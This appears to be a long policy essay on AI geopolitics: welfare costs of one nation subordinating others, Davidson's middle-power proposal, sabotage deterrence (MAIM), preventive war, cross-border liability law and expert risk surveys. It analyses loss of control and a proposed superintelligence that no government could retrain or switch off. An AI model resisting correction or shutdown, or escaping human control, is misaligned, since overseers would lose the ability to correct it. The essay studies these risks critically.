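On a welfare account, what matters is how well people's lives go. Suppose we measure this only by consumption and length of life, and assume, as Jones does, that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The table gives the change in an average person's welfare as a percentage of the present value of being alive. As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

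| Subordinate and ten times richer than today, compared with | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life today | 38% gain | 15% gain |
| Being independent and twenty times richer than today | 12% loss | 0.8% loss |

The top row attributes all growth from AI to the developer nation. If other countries could have had that growth without obeying anyone, the bottom row is the fair comparison. Even then, the loss is under 1 per cent if γ is 2, because people who are already ten times richer would gain little from doubling their income.

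These figures do not include the value of independence. A welfare account can include it if people care about it, and their choices give some idea of how much they do. Someone who accepts a 1-in-10 risk of death to free their country presumably values its freedom at least a tenth as much as their life. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would be worth only 17 per cent of the present value of life, so no amount of money could compensate people who value independence more than that. But the evidence from wars of independence is hard to interpret, because volunteers are not typical of the population, conscripts did not choose the risk, and many people fought to stop killing and robbery as well as foreign rule.

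Some philosophers think that being in another's power is bad even if nobody minds it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. In the standard example, a slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master chooses. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), argues that domination is worse when the weaker side depends on the relationship, when the stronger side has more power within it, and when no effective rules limit the use of that power.

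Pettit later applied his view to relations between states. On this account, a country that gets cheap and excellent AI from a friendly developer nation is dominated if that nation could withdraw it at will and the country could not cope without it. A second supplier or a contract that courts could enforce would reduce the domination, but more generous terms would not.

Matthew Kramer objects that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but only wants to live alone in the hills. The neighbours seem nearly as free as they would be without him. This is persuasive for a giant whose character we know and who has no successors, but governments change. If each new American government had a 5 per cent chance of being willing to abuse its power over other countries, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one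 of ten would be willing. Over a few decades, other countries would therefore suffer a serious loss of freedom even on Kramer's account.

A third view values self-government itself. If an AI that nobody could alter enforced fair rules and protected every country equally, nobody could use it to dominate anyone, and everyone might be rich. But if people later decided that one of the rules was wrong, they could not change it. On this view that would be a loss, because a people should make its own laws, even mistaken ones.

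Dictatorships are a hard case for all of these views. People who can't choose their own government have less self-government to lose, and a foreign government might treat them better. The dictators would lose the most. But permanent subordination would still take away the population's chance to govern itself later, as people in many former dictatorships now do.

The size of the loss depends heavily on which account is used. If subordination is a tenth as bad as death, subordinating a country of 50 million people is as bad as 5 million deaths. If it is a hundredth as bad, the figure is 500,000. If growth outweighs it, there is no net loss. The welfare account seems incomplete, because under it a developer nation could justifiably buy any country's obedience with goods that cost almost nothing to make. But it would be just as strange to treat a rich, safe population under light foreign influence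 as if most of its people had died. A defensible guess, though only a guess, is that coercion on particular matters is a few hundredths as bad as death, and permanent rule is at least a tenth as bad.

### The case for a benign leading power

A leading power could also prevent disasters, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will. In a 2026 proposal for middle powers, published in Forethought's newsletter, Davidson acknowledges that a world with several strong powers is more prone to war, encourages countries to race with dangerous technology, and makes biological weapons harder to control.

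Suppose that, without a leading power, there is a 10 per cent chance of a war or an engineered pandemic that kills 30 per cent of humanity. Each person then has a 3 per cent chance of being killed. If a leading power halved the chance of catastrophe, it would reduce each person's risk of death by 1.5 percentage points. People should then accept the leader's rule only if they think subordination is less than 1.5 per cent as bad as death.

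This comparison assumes the leader stays benign. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a later government abuses its power, and a loss of 0.3 per person if it does, the expected loss is 0.12, eight times what the leader saves. Davidson calls a dominant United States a single point of failure, because no other country would be strong enough to resist it if its political system broke down. He also thinks many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one, though he lives in Britain and admits he is biased.

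The case for a leading nation is strongest when its authority over other countries is narrow. Preventing an engineered pandemic may require inspectors in every advanced biology laboratory, but it doesn't require control over other countries' taxes, courts or elections. A treaty might provide the inspectors without giving any nation that broader control. We should therefore credit subordination only with preventing the disasters that more limited arrangements could not.

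### When the developer nation gains

A selfish government would have no reason to refuse a free safeguard against an epidemic abroad. But it might refuse a free safeguard that kept other nations from becoming subordinate to it, because it would lose the minerals, votes and favourable contracts it could otherwise demand from them.

If subordination benefits each person in the developer nation by 0.02 on the same scale and harms each person abroad by 0.1, the excess foreign risk is 0.12, or 120 per cent of the loss abroad. Better evidence would not help, since a government that became more certain of this outcome would pursue it harder.

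The benefit of subordinating other nations may be small, however. A country that trades freely with rich neighbours can gain more than one that forces them to sell cheaply, and coercion makes enemies. Davidson doubts that control over other nations is an important American goal. Even so, the officials who decide may value power more than the average citizen does.

In principle, other countries could pay the developer nation not to subordinate them. If the developer nation stood to gain $1 trillion a year from subordination and the others stood to lose $3 trillion, a payment of $2 trillion a year would leave everyone better off. But a nation with overwhelming superiority could take the money and break its promise. The other countries could protect themselves only by making the promise binding before the developer nation became that strong.

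### Rule by a group within the developer nation

The calculation so far treats the people of the developer nation as winners, which is right only if they control the AI, or at least the government that does. If a few officials or executives used AI systems loyal to them to seize power, ordinary Americans would be under their rule too.

This calculation assumes that Americans ruled by a small group would lose 0.1 per person, the same as foreigners. The harm would be shared almost equally, because the group would have too few members to affect the average. If a small group ruled in 30 per cent of cases of subordination, and Americans gained 0.02 in the rest, the average American's expected loss would be 0.016. The excess of the foreign loss over the American one would fall from 120 to 84 per cent of the loss abroad. If a small group would rule in more than a sixth of cases, the average American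 should expect to lose from AI that makes subordination possible.

This gives American citizens a selfish reason to oppose such AI, but it gives no such reason to people who might join the ruling group. Laws that stop officials from using AI against Americans would make a seizure of power less likely, but they could leave the government free to coerce other countries.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how much one company can do. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic in January 2026, Mint's report on the lifting of the controls recounts, and later signed a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work. A company can refuse to take part, but its refusal achieves little if a competitor will do the same job. (The report doesn't give the terms OpenAI agreed to, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon got everything it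 wanted.)

The June order also divided people inside the United States by nationality. A French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would have lost access to a model she had helped build, while an American colleague could legally have kept using it.

The nation is still the right unit for determining who has legal authority over AI companies and whose voters can remove the people in charge, but it is less reliable for determining who gains. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, but they have an interest in the health of American democracy, because a group that had already escaped control at home would be even less likely than an accountable government to accept limits abroad.

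### The Vassal's Wager

Many countries would try to protect themselves by staying close to the developer nation they trust most. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The paper considers a world without international agreements on dangerous AI, in which the best AI also does the research that produces better AI. In that world, the leader's advantage grows until the leader can overpower everyone else. A superpower that sees itself falling behind may attack before the leader becomes too strong, and AI may escape human control before anyone wins.

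An ally of one superpower needs its patron to develop superintelligence first, keep it under control, and avoid a hugely destructive war with its rival. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. If there were a 50 per cent chance that the patron came first, an 80 per cent chance that it kept control, an 80 per cent chance that it avoided war, and a 70 per cent chance that it treated its ally well, the chance of all four would be 22 per cent.

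Joining one side seems risky, but a country that stayed neutral would still face most of the danger. An uncontrolled AI would kill people in neutral and allied countries alike, and smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests in both. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on what the country could otherwise achieve. If it could slow the race by withholding chips or pressing for a joint pause, joining one side might waste its best opportunity. A country with no such influence would give up much less by joining.

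The argument also depends on the leader's advantage growing without limit. In Sytsma's model for RAND, a fifth or more of leads fade. If that happened, an ally of the leader might keep some choice of partners. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says its predictions are much less certain if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. But it says that even then, middle powers could lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated much of the middle powers' economies.

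In 2025, President Emmanuel Macron of France rejected the idea behind the wager, saying there is "no such thing as happy vassalage" (quoted by Chatham House). Pettit would agree, but on a welfare account, how bad vassalage is depends on how rich and how safe the vassal is.

### An AI that refuses to crush other countries

Davidson addresses his proposal to liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries. He expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could end up producing as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. He therefore argues that middle powers should use the leverage they have now, while the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China.

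In the first stage, they would try to stay economically and militarily strong. They would demand frontier AI on the same terms American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. To deter a cutoff, they could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and use American AI widely. Wide use would also make them more dependent, so it helps only if the companies would lose enough from a cutoff to fight for their foreign customers. Davidson thinks continued access might be enough, because much of the value from AI may go to people who own factories, brands and expertise, most of which are outside the United States.

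If the United States refused, the middle powers would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far from what governments would consider today. He also suggests installing kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal after developing superintelligence. That would make the promise more binding, but the United States would have to give foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable property, and a hacker or a false alarm might trigger the switches.

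The second stage is a backup, in which the United States would design superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. Other countries might become economically unimportant, but their people could be wealthy and free from American interference. In the optimistic case, the United States would give up an option it didn't much want in exchange for cooperation.

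Davidson also gives the pessimistic case. The promise would be truly binding only if no future American government could retrain the AI, turn it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb its data centres. The United States would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, which he says might "seem insane" to Americans. Other countries would also find the promise very hard to check. Inspecting the training would not be enough, because they would need to know whether any combination of people and other AIs could later overpower the one that refuses. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

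An AI that people can't retrain or switch off is what safety researchers fear in a loss of control. If its designers made a mistake, nobody could correct it. Suppose handing control to such an AI cut the chance of subordination from 20 to 10 per cent but raised the chance of a fatal loss of control from 5 to 6 per cent. People abroad would benefit only if subordination was more than a tenth as bad as death. The developer nation would bear the added risk of death and give up whatever it might have gained from domination, so it would need a large reward to agree.

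A weaker version is more practical. If military AI refused to carry out illegal attacks on other countries, a government planning one would first have to retrain or replace the AI. That might take months and involve many people, some of whom might object or warn the target. The same refusal could protect Americans from a coup if it also covered orders to use force against their own institutions. This safeguard would be easier to correct if it went wrong, though it would not be permanent. Davidson thinks the realistic path is gradual, with more and more control passing to AI that refuses such orders and no clear moment when people lose the ability to take it back.

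He urges middle powers to start now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. They could ask to see the written rules that govern how AI in the American government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Congo and Bangladesh have far less to bargain with. They would be protected only if the middle powers insisted on a rule that covered every country, and once Britain or Japan had secured its own position, it might not use much of its leverage to help them.

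## How harm abroad returns to the developer nation

A disaster that begins in another country can hurt the developer nation. Infections and malicious software cross borders, a ruined economy stops trading, a rival may strike back, and victims may demand compensation. If a government expects enough harm to return, it has a selfish reason to prevent harm abroad.

The return rate is the loss per person at home caused by a harm abroad, divided by the loss per person abroad. Suppose a disaster causes each foreigner a loss of 0.01, on a scale where death is 1, and directly harms nobody in the United States. With a return rate of 25 per cent, each American loses 0.0025, and the excess falls from 100 to 75 per cent of the foreign loss. The headcount share hardly changes, because there are so few Americans that their total loss is only about 1 per cent of the total abroad.

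### Disease and malicious software

An epidemic that starts abroad can reach the developer nation within weeks. China reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 three weeks later. By the end of 2021, the American death rate was about one and a half times the rate elsewhere, so the return rate was nearly 150 per cent. In Murray and colleagues' projection of a new 1918 influenza, it is only 10 per cent. (Both American death rates already include infections that came from abroad, so we should not add this return a second time.)

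Malicious software that copies itself can return within hours if the developer nation uses the same systems as the country it harms. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, yet the program also infected Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. NotPetya relied partly on a stolen hacking tool that, by most accounts, came from the US National Security Agency, and American companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rich country has more computers per person than a poor one, so the return rate for such a program could exceed 100 per cent.

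Attackers can lower the return rate by choosing their targets. Some criminal programs check a computer's language settings and do not attack machines set to Russian. Many harms from AI, such as a stolen tax record or a mistranslated prescription, also do not copy themselves. They hurt people in one country, so their return rate by this route is close to zero.

Harm can also return more slowly, through the models themselves. Tran points out that faulty outputs from a weakly regulated country can end up in the data that companies use to train later models. The errors could then harm users in the developer nation, though probably not until those models are released.

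### Lost trade and chips

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war in which China invades Taiwan and the United States intervenes would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of its output. Insurance Journal (2026) republished the analysis, and Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports the losses by country.

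| Economy | Fall in output in the first year |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |
| World | 9.6% |

Taiwan produces less than 1 per cent of world output, so its own losses would be less than a twentieth of total losses. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would lose around $1.8 trillion. The rest of the world would lose 10.6 per cent of its output on average. Relative to income, the American loss would be about 60 per cent of that, and this ratio is the American return rate.

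Much of the damage would come through chips. Asia Business Daily lists losses of 15.5 per cent from semiconductors, 6 per cent from trade and 1.5 per cent from finance. These add up to 23 per cent, so they appear to make up South Korea's total loss. American companies would suffer too. TSMC's ten largest customers include Nvidia and Apple, and iPhone sales could fall by 90 per cent.

The American figure is probably too high for a disaster that only stopped Taiwan's factories, because in this scenario the United States is also fighting a war. A blockade is a closer comparison. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research body in Sydney, estimates that a Chinese blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of output, in the first year. China's economy would shrink by about 7 per cent and Taiwan's by nearly 40 per cent, according to the institute's website, Vision of Humanity.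 Taipei Times (2023) reports that the two economies would bear almost 60 per cent of the loss. If other countries shared the rest in proportion to output, the United States would lose about 1.4 per cent of its GDP, a return rate of roughly 40 per cent.

These models' estimates differ less on the total loss than on how it is divided among countries. USIP's *Costly Conflict* cites an earlier Bloomberg estimate that also put the world's loss at about a tenth of output, but China's at 16.7 per cent instead of 11. The American share could be just as uncertain.

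Few countries matter as much to the American economy as Taiwan, a major chipmaker. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reports that industries which use chips directly produce 5.6 per cent of the world's value added, or nearly $6 trillion. Bangladesh, by contrast, has about 170 million people but produces roughly 0.4 per cent of world output. If a disaster killed a tenth of its people and halved its output, the world would lose some $220 billion of production a year. If Americans lost 10 cents for each of those dollars, they would lose $22 billion a year.

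Meanwhile, 17 million people would be dead. Even if we valued each life at only $300,000, in line with Bangladeshi incomes, those deaths would be a loss of $5 trillion, more than 200 times what returned to the United States. Trade passes on part of the loss in production but almost none of the loss of life. So its effect is strongest for disasters in countries that make things Americans need, and weakest where most of the harm is deaths among poor people.

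### Sabotage by a rival

A rival that expects harm from a developer nation's AI can sabotage the project before the harm occurs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already deters any country from openly trying to dominate the others with AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

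They start from the position of a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it has reason to disable the project before it is finished. The paper sets out steps of increasing severity:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the developers' messages or hacking their phones |
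| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code or disabling a data centre's power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Data centres would be difficult to defend. One above ground has no protection from hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, recruit an insider or threaten other property.

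Hendrycks and colleagues expect this deterrence to need active maintenance. They want the powers to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, to put large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a consumer chatbot. They see the resulting stalemate as a temporary period in which states could work out how to verify what the others are doing.

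How much harm returns to the developer nation depends on how far the attacker goes. Sabotaging a training run might set a company back a few months, while strikes on data centres and power plants could make the developer nation lose more than it would have gained from dominance. A cyberattack takes hours once the hackers have access, though getting access may take much longer.

A developer that blames a failed training run on faulty chips will start again, so covert sabotage works as a deterrent only if the developer knows that a rival is willing and able to attack. Rivals and the developer also have to agree on which projects are too dangerous, or rivals may attack when no one has made a bid for dominance. Sabotage delays a project, and the delay protects other countries permanently only if they use the time to negotiate something better.

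### The argument that a race invites preventive war

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think threats like these could lead to war. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument. Such an advantage would have to include a way around nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories.

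For a rival trying to stop the United States from building superintelligence, a full nuclear exchange would be no better than an American victory. The rival might hope, however, to keep the war small by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or, in the worst case, tactical nuclear weapons. It would have to act before the United States finished, because if superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage, the rival could no longer deter it.

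Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- It hides its progress. That is unlikely, because rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals think they can win. The race must then be so close that the United States cannot afford to slow down for safety.

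Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals that cannot steal the American models have more reason to attack. If their spies can steal the models, the rivals keep up and the lead disappears.

The paper concludes that each side would rather hold back than race, provided it trusts the other to do the same. In its illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Holding back is therefore better if a state thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Real governments may value victory much more highly. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to 50 per cent.

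The two papers describe much the same threat but differ about what it would lead to. The threat would be more likely to prevent a race if both sides recognised it early, before either had invested heavily. If one side noticed late that it was about to lose, the threat would be more likely to start a war. A nuclear exchange in such a war could cause famine on several continents, including in countries that took no part in the fighting.

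### States without large arsenals

Both arguments are about superpowers. To see whether a smaller state could make the same threat, suppose the developer nation is about to gain permanent rule over other nations, which would mean a loss of 0.1 for each person in those nations. A state gains from attacking if it expects to avoid a greater loss than it would suffer from retaliation. The figures are hypothetical.

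| | Nuclear-armed rival | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack stops the project | 50% | 5% |
| Expected loss avoided, per person | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Chance of heavy retaliation | 10% | 50% |
| Loss per person from heavy retaliation | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss from retaliation, per person | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Better to attack? | Yes | No |

Retaliation against the small state is more likely because it cannot answer with nuclear weapons. Its threat is therefore hard to believe, even though it has as much to lose from subordination as the rival does. (The rival, alarmingly, would accept a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills three in ten of its people.)

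A country can take the early steps without an arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies, and an insider with the right access could damage a project for any government that paid or blackmailed them. So a middle power with good hackers might cause some delay. But if the United States responded with sanctions or a cyberattack, the middle power could not credibly threaten to escalate. Some middle powers might turn to biological or chemical weapons as a cheaper deterrent, which would make everyone less safe.

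Small states could instead rely on one superpower to deter another. If China stopped an American bid for world domination, Bangladesh would benefit without contributing anything. China would have far less reason to risk war over an epidemic that an American company had caused in Bangladesh, or over a mining contract that Washington had demanded there. Deterrence by a third party therefore protects small states from the worst cases of subordination but not from most of the milder ones.

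### The rule against harm across borders

The law on cross-border harm began with fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, which damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States brought its complaint against Canada, and the two governments agreed to arbitrate. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the most recent damage, on top of the $350,000 Canada had already agreed to pay. In 1941 it ruled that no country may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set limits on the smelter's future emissions.

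Later decisions and declarations widened the rule. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration and the 1992 Rio Declaration extended the duty to environmental damage from any activity under a state's jurisdiction or control. In 1996 the court confirmed that this duty was part of international law.

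The rule mainly requires due diligence, which means a government must take reasonable steps to prevent significant harm but does not have to guarantee that none occurs. An American company's mistake is not automatically a breach by the United States. The victim state would usually have to show that the US government knew or should have known of the danger and failed to act. When a government's own forces or spies use AI illegally abroad, the state is directly responsible. In both cases, a state that breaks the law must stop and make full reparation.

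It is unclear how far the no-harm rule covers harm from AI, since nearly all the cases involve physical or environmental damage. The rule would probably cover harm from a pathogen, but it is harder to apply to a copied database or a corrupted payment system.

### A duty to regulate catastrophic risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have an international duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument rests partly on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but treaties and courts also apply it to public health. The three law professors say it now covers dangerous technology in general, and they quote the warning "The proof, we fear, will kill us," which small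 island states gave in the 1991 climate negotiations.

Under human rights law, the right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing them. The threat need not be imminent, and the UN Human Rights Committee has considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The duty also covers private activity, including that of companies, which human rights law does not bind directly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on its territory. A developer nation would therefore have to assess the risk, license and supervise AI companies, and provide a remedy for victims.

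The argument is strongest where it relies on the right to life, because courts and committees already hear claims based on that right. The part that relies on the precautionary principle is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers disagree about whether the principle applies outside environmental law and whether it obliges states to act or only permits them to. They also do not specify what the regulation should contain.

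The duty would be hard to enforce against either developer nation. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but has long maintained that the treaty does not apply outside American territory. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state as customary law. That may be correct, but it does not give a foreign victim a court to go to.

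Their argument also does little for countries at risk of subordination, which can happen without any deaths. They describe the best outcome as powerful AI that people control and that helps humanity flourish, but they don't ask which people control it.

### What a victim state could recover

If a developer nation's AI caused a disaster tomorrow, a victim state would have no assured way to make it pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given any. Older disasters show what victims have obtained by agreement or in court:

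| Harm | Claim | Paid or awarded | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet satellite scatters radioactive debris over Canada, 1978 | C$6 million | C$3 million | 3 |
| Gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, 1984 | $3.3 billion | $470 million | 4 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | No state claimed | Nothing | – |
| Ugandan invasion of Congo, from 1998 | More than $11 billion | $325 million | 24 |

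States that did claim got between 3 and 50 per cent of what they asked for. These percentages are not the return rates discussed earlier, since claims may be inflated or leave out much of the harm. A developer nation that refused to negotiate over an AI disaster might pay nothing. Australia could claim little for the OpenAI agent's intrusion, because it has little financial loss to prove.

A victim can also sue the company. The victim's own courts could order compensation and seize the company's local property, but a company that sells through the internet may have almost no property there. American courts have more power to collect, though they can send a foreign case back to the country where the harm occurred, as one did with the Bhopal case. Tran adds that AI victims struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system and which of several companies in several countries caused it.

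International nuclear law offers one way around these problems. Under the Paris Convention, a reactor's operator is liable even if it was not at fault, and victims bring all their claims through that operator. The money comes in three layers:

| Who pays | Minimum cover |
|---|---|
| The operator's private insurance | €700 million |
| The country's national funds | €500 million |
| The member states together | €300 million |

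No similar treaty exists for AI, and Tran doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily. A reactor has one operator with a great deal of capital, whereas an AI product may combine a large company's model with a tiny firm's application. The tiny firm would go bankrupt if the law made it liable. Poor countries might not be able to afford the required cover, and rich ones might object to public money paying for private companies' mistakes. Rivalry between the United States and China gives both a reason to let other countries bear the losses.

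Even with such a treaty, the total of €1.5 billion would provide only €150,000 for each of 10,000 deaths, or €1,500 for each of a million. The threat of liability could still change a company's behaviour, because the first layer raises its insurance premiums before any harm occurs.

The developer nation can face diplomatic consequences within weeks of an incident. Foreign governments can question the company's executives, restrict its products or refuse to cooperate with Washington on other issues. Restrictions in a large market such as the European Union could be expensive for the company. A small country, though, may suffer more from losing access to the product than the company does from losing customers there.

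### When the developer is far ahead

All four channels depend on the developer nation being vulnerable to what happens in other countries, and a growing lead in AI can reduce that vulnerability. Better medicine could stop a foreign epidemic at the border. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home so that a crisis in Taiwan would damage the country less. This is sensible for American security, but it would also reduce the share of harm to Taiwan that returns to the United States.

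Retaliation depends heavily on timing. Suppose a developer nation would gain $1 trillion by subordinating other countries, but sabotage would prevent that gain and cost the nation $4 trillion.

| Chance that rivals succeed in sabotage | Expected gain from going ahead |
|---|---|
| 40% | −$1 trillion |
| 20% | 0 |
| 10% | $0.5 trillion |

The threat of sabotage is enough to deter the leader while rivals are close behind. If AI then helps the leader find spies, repair its systems and shoot down missiles, the chance of sabotage may fall below 20 per cent, too low to deter it. Rivals that see this coming have the strongest reason to attack just before it happens. A slow economic takeover might never create such a moment, because no single month's growth would justify a war.

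Nicaragua's experience shows how little the law can do against a much stronger state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that it owed reparations. The United States refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991.

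The same judgment found that cutting off aid, reducing sugar imports by 90 per cent and imposing a trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A developer nation that threatened to withdraw AI services from a dependent country might therefore be acting lawfully, unless a treaty or contract forbade it.

Subordination also does not spread between countries as a disease does, and a subordinate country can keep supplying its minerals. The developer nation would then have little to fear from any of the four channels.

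## How much of the total risk is external

A developer nation would bear little of the harm from subordination, so the share of the total risk it would ignore depends heavily on how likely subordination is compared with extinction, regional catastrophe and misuse abroad.

### What experts think is likely

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic harm could be more than a million deaths,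 more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if nobody takes new measures | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |

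The estimates for deliberate attacks and concentrated power are nearly equal, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15 to 28 per cent and 12 to 25 per cent respectively, overlap too much to rank one above the other. Adding the rows together would also be wrong, because an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

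The definition of catastrophe covers harms of very different sizes. It includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The experts also rated vulnerability, but by role and industry instead of by country. They considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power among the least. A Californian and a Bangladeshi can both belong to the affected public, so these ratings do not separate harm at home from harm abroad. The figure for concentrated power does not separate them either, because it could refer to a few companies gaining power over Americans or to the United States gaining power over Bangladesh.

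AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which the group collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and the group analysed 1,580 answers. The median estimate of the probability of the worst outcomes was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

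The 2023 wording of the question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People often leave out disempowerment when they describe the result. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes it as roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all".

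For the division between countries, merging the two outcomes does little harm, since everyone would lose control together. But the question leaves out subordination.

Some forecasts separate extinction from other disasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 12 per cent for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Their median for extinction from AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, was 3 per cent. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 2.1 per cent for the catastrophe and 0.38 per cent for extinction. Both groups therefore thought that an AI catastrophe of this size would usually leave many survivors.

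The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about the same threshold in May and June 2026. In its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The forecast for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was 62 per cent by 2050. The experts most often expected this smaller event to come from faulty infrastructure or cyberattacks.

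These thresholds do not specify where the victims live. A tenth of humanity could mean one person in ten in every country, or more than half the population of Africa. Researchers could survey experts on the death rate they would expect from each disaster in the developer nation and elsewhere.

The choice of outcomes also changes how much people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. When the question also covered large falls in population and very low wellbeing over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Even this broader question would not cover a subordinate country whose people were rich and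 content.

Experts disagree about which danger comes first. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and calls centralised control of the technology the biggest danger, TVW reports. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. A probability of extinction is hard to test that way, so the numbers below are example inputs, not estimates.

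### The four classes added together

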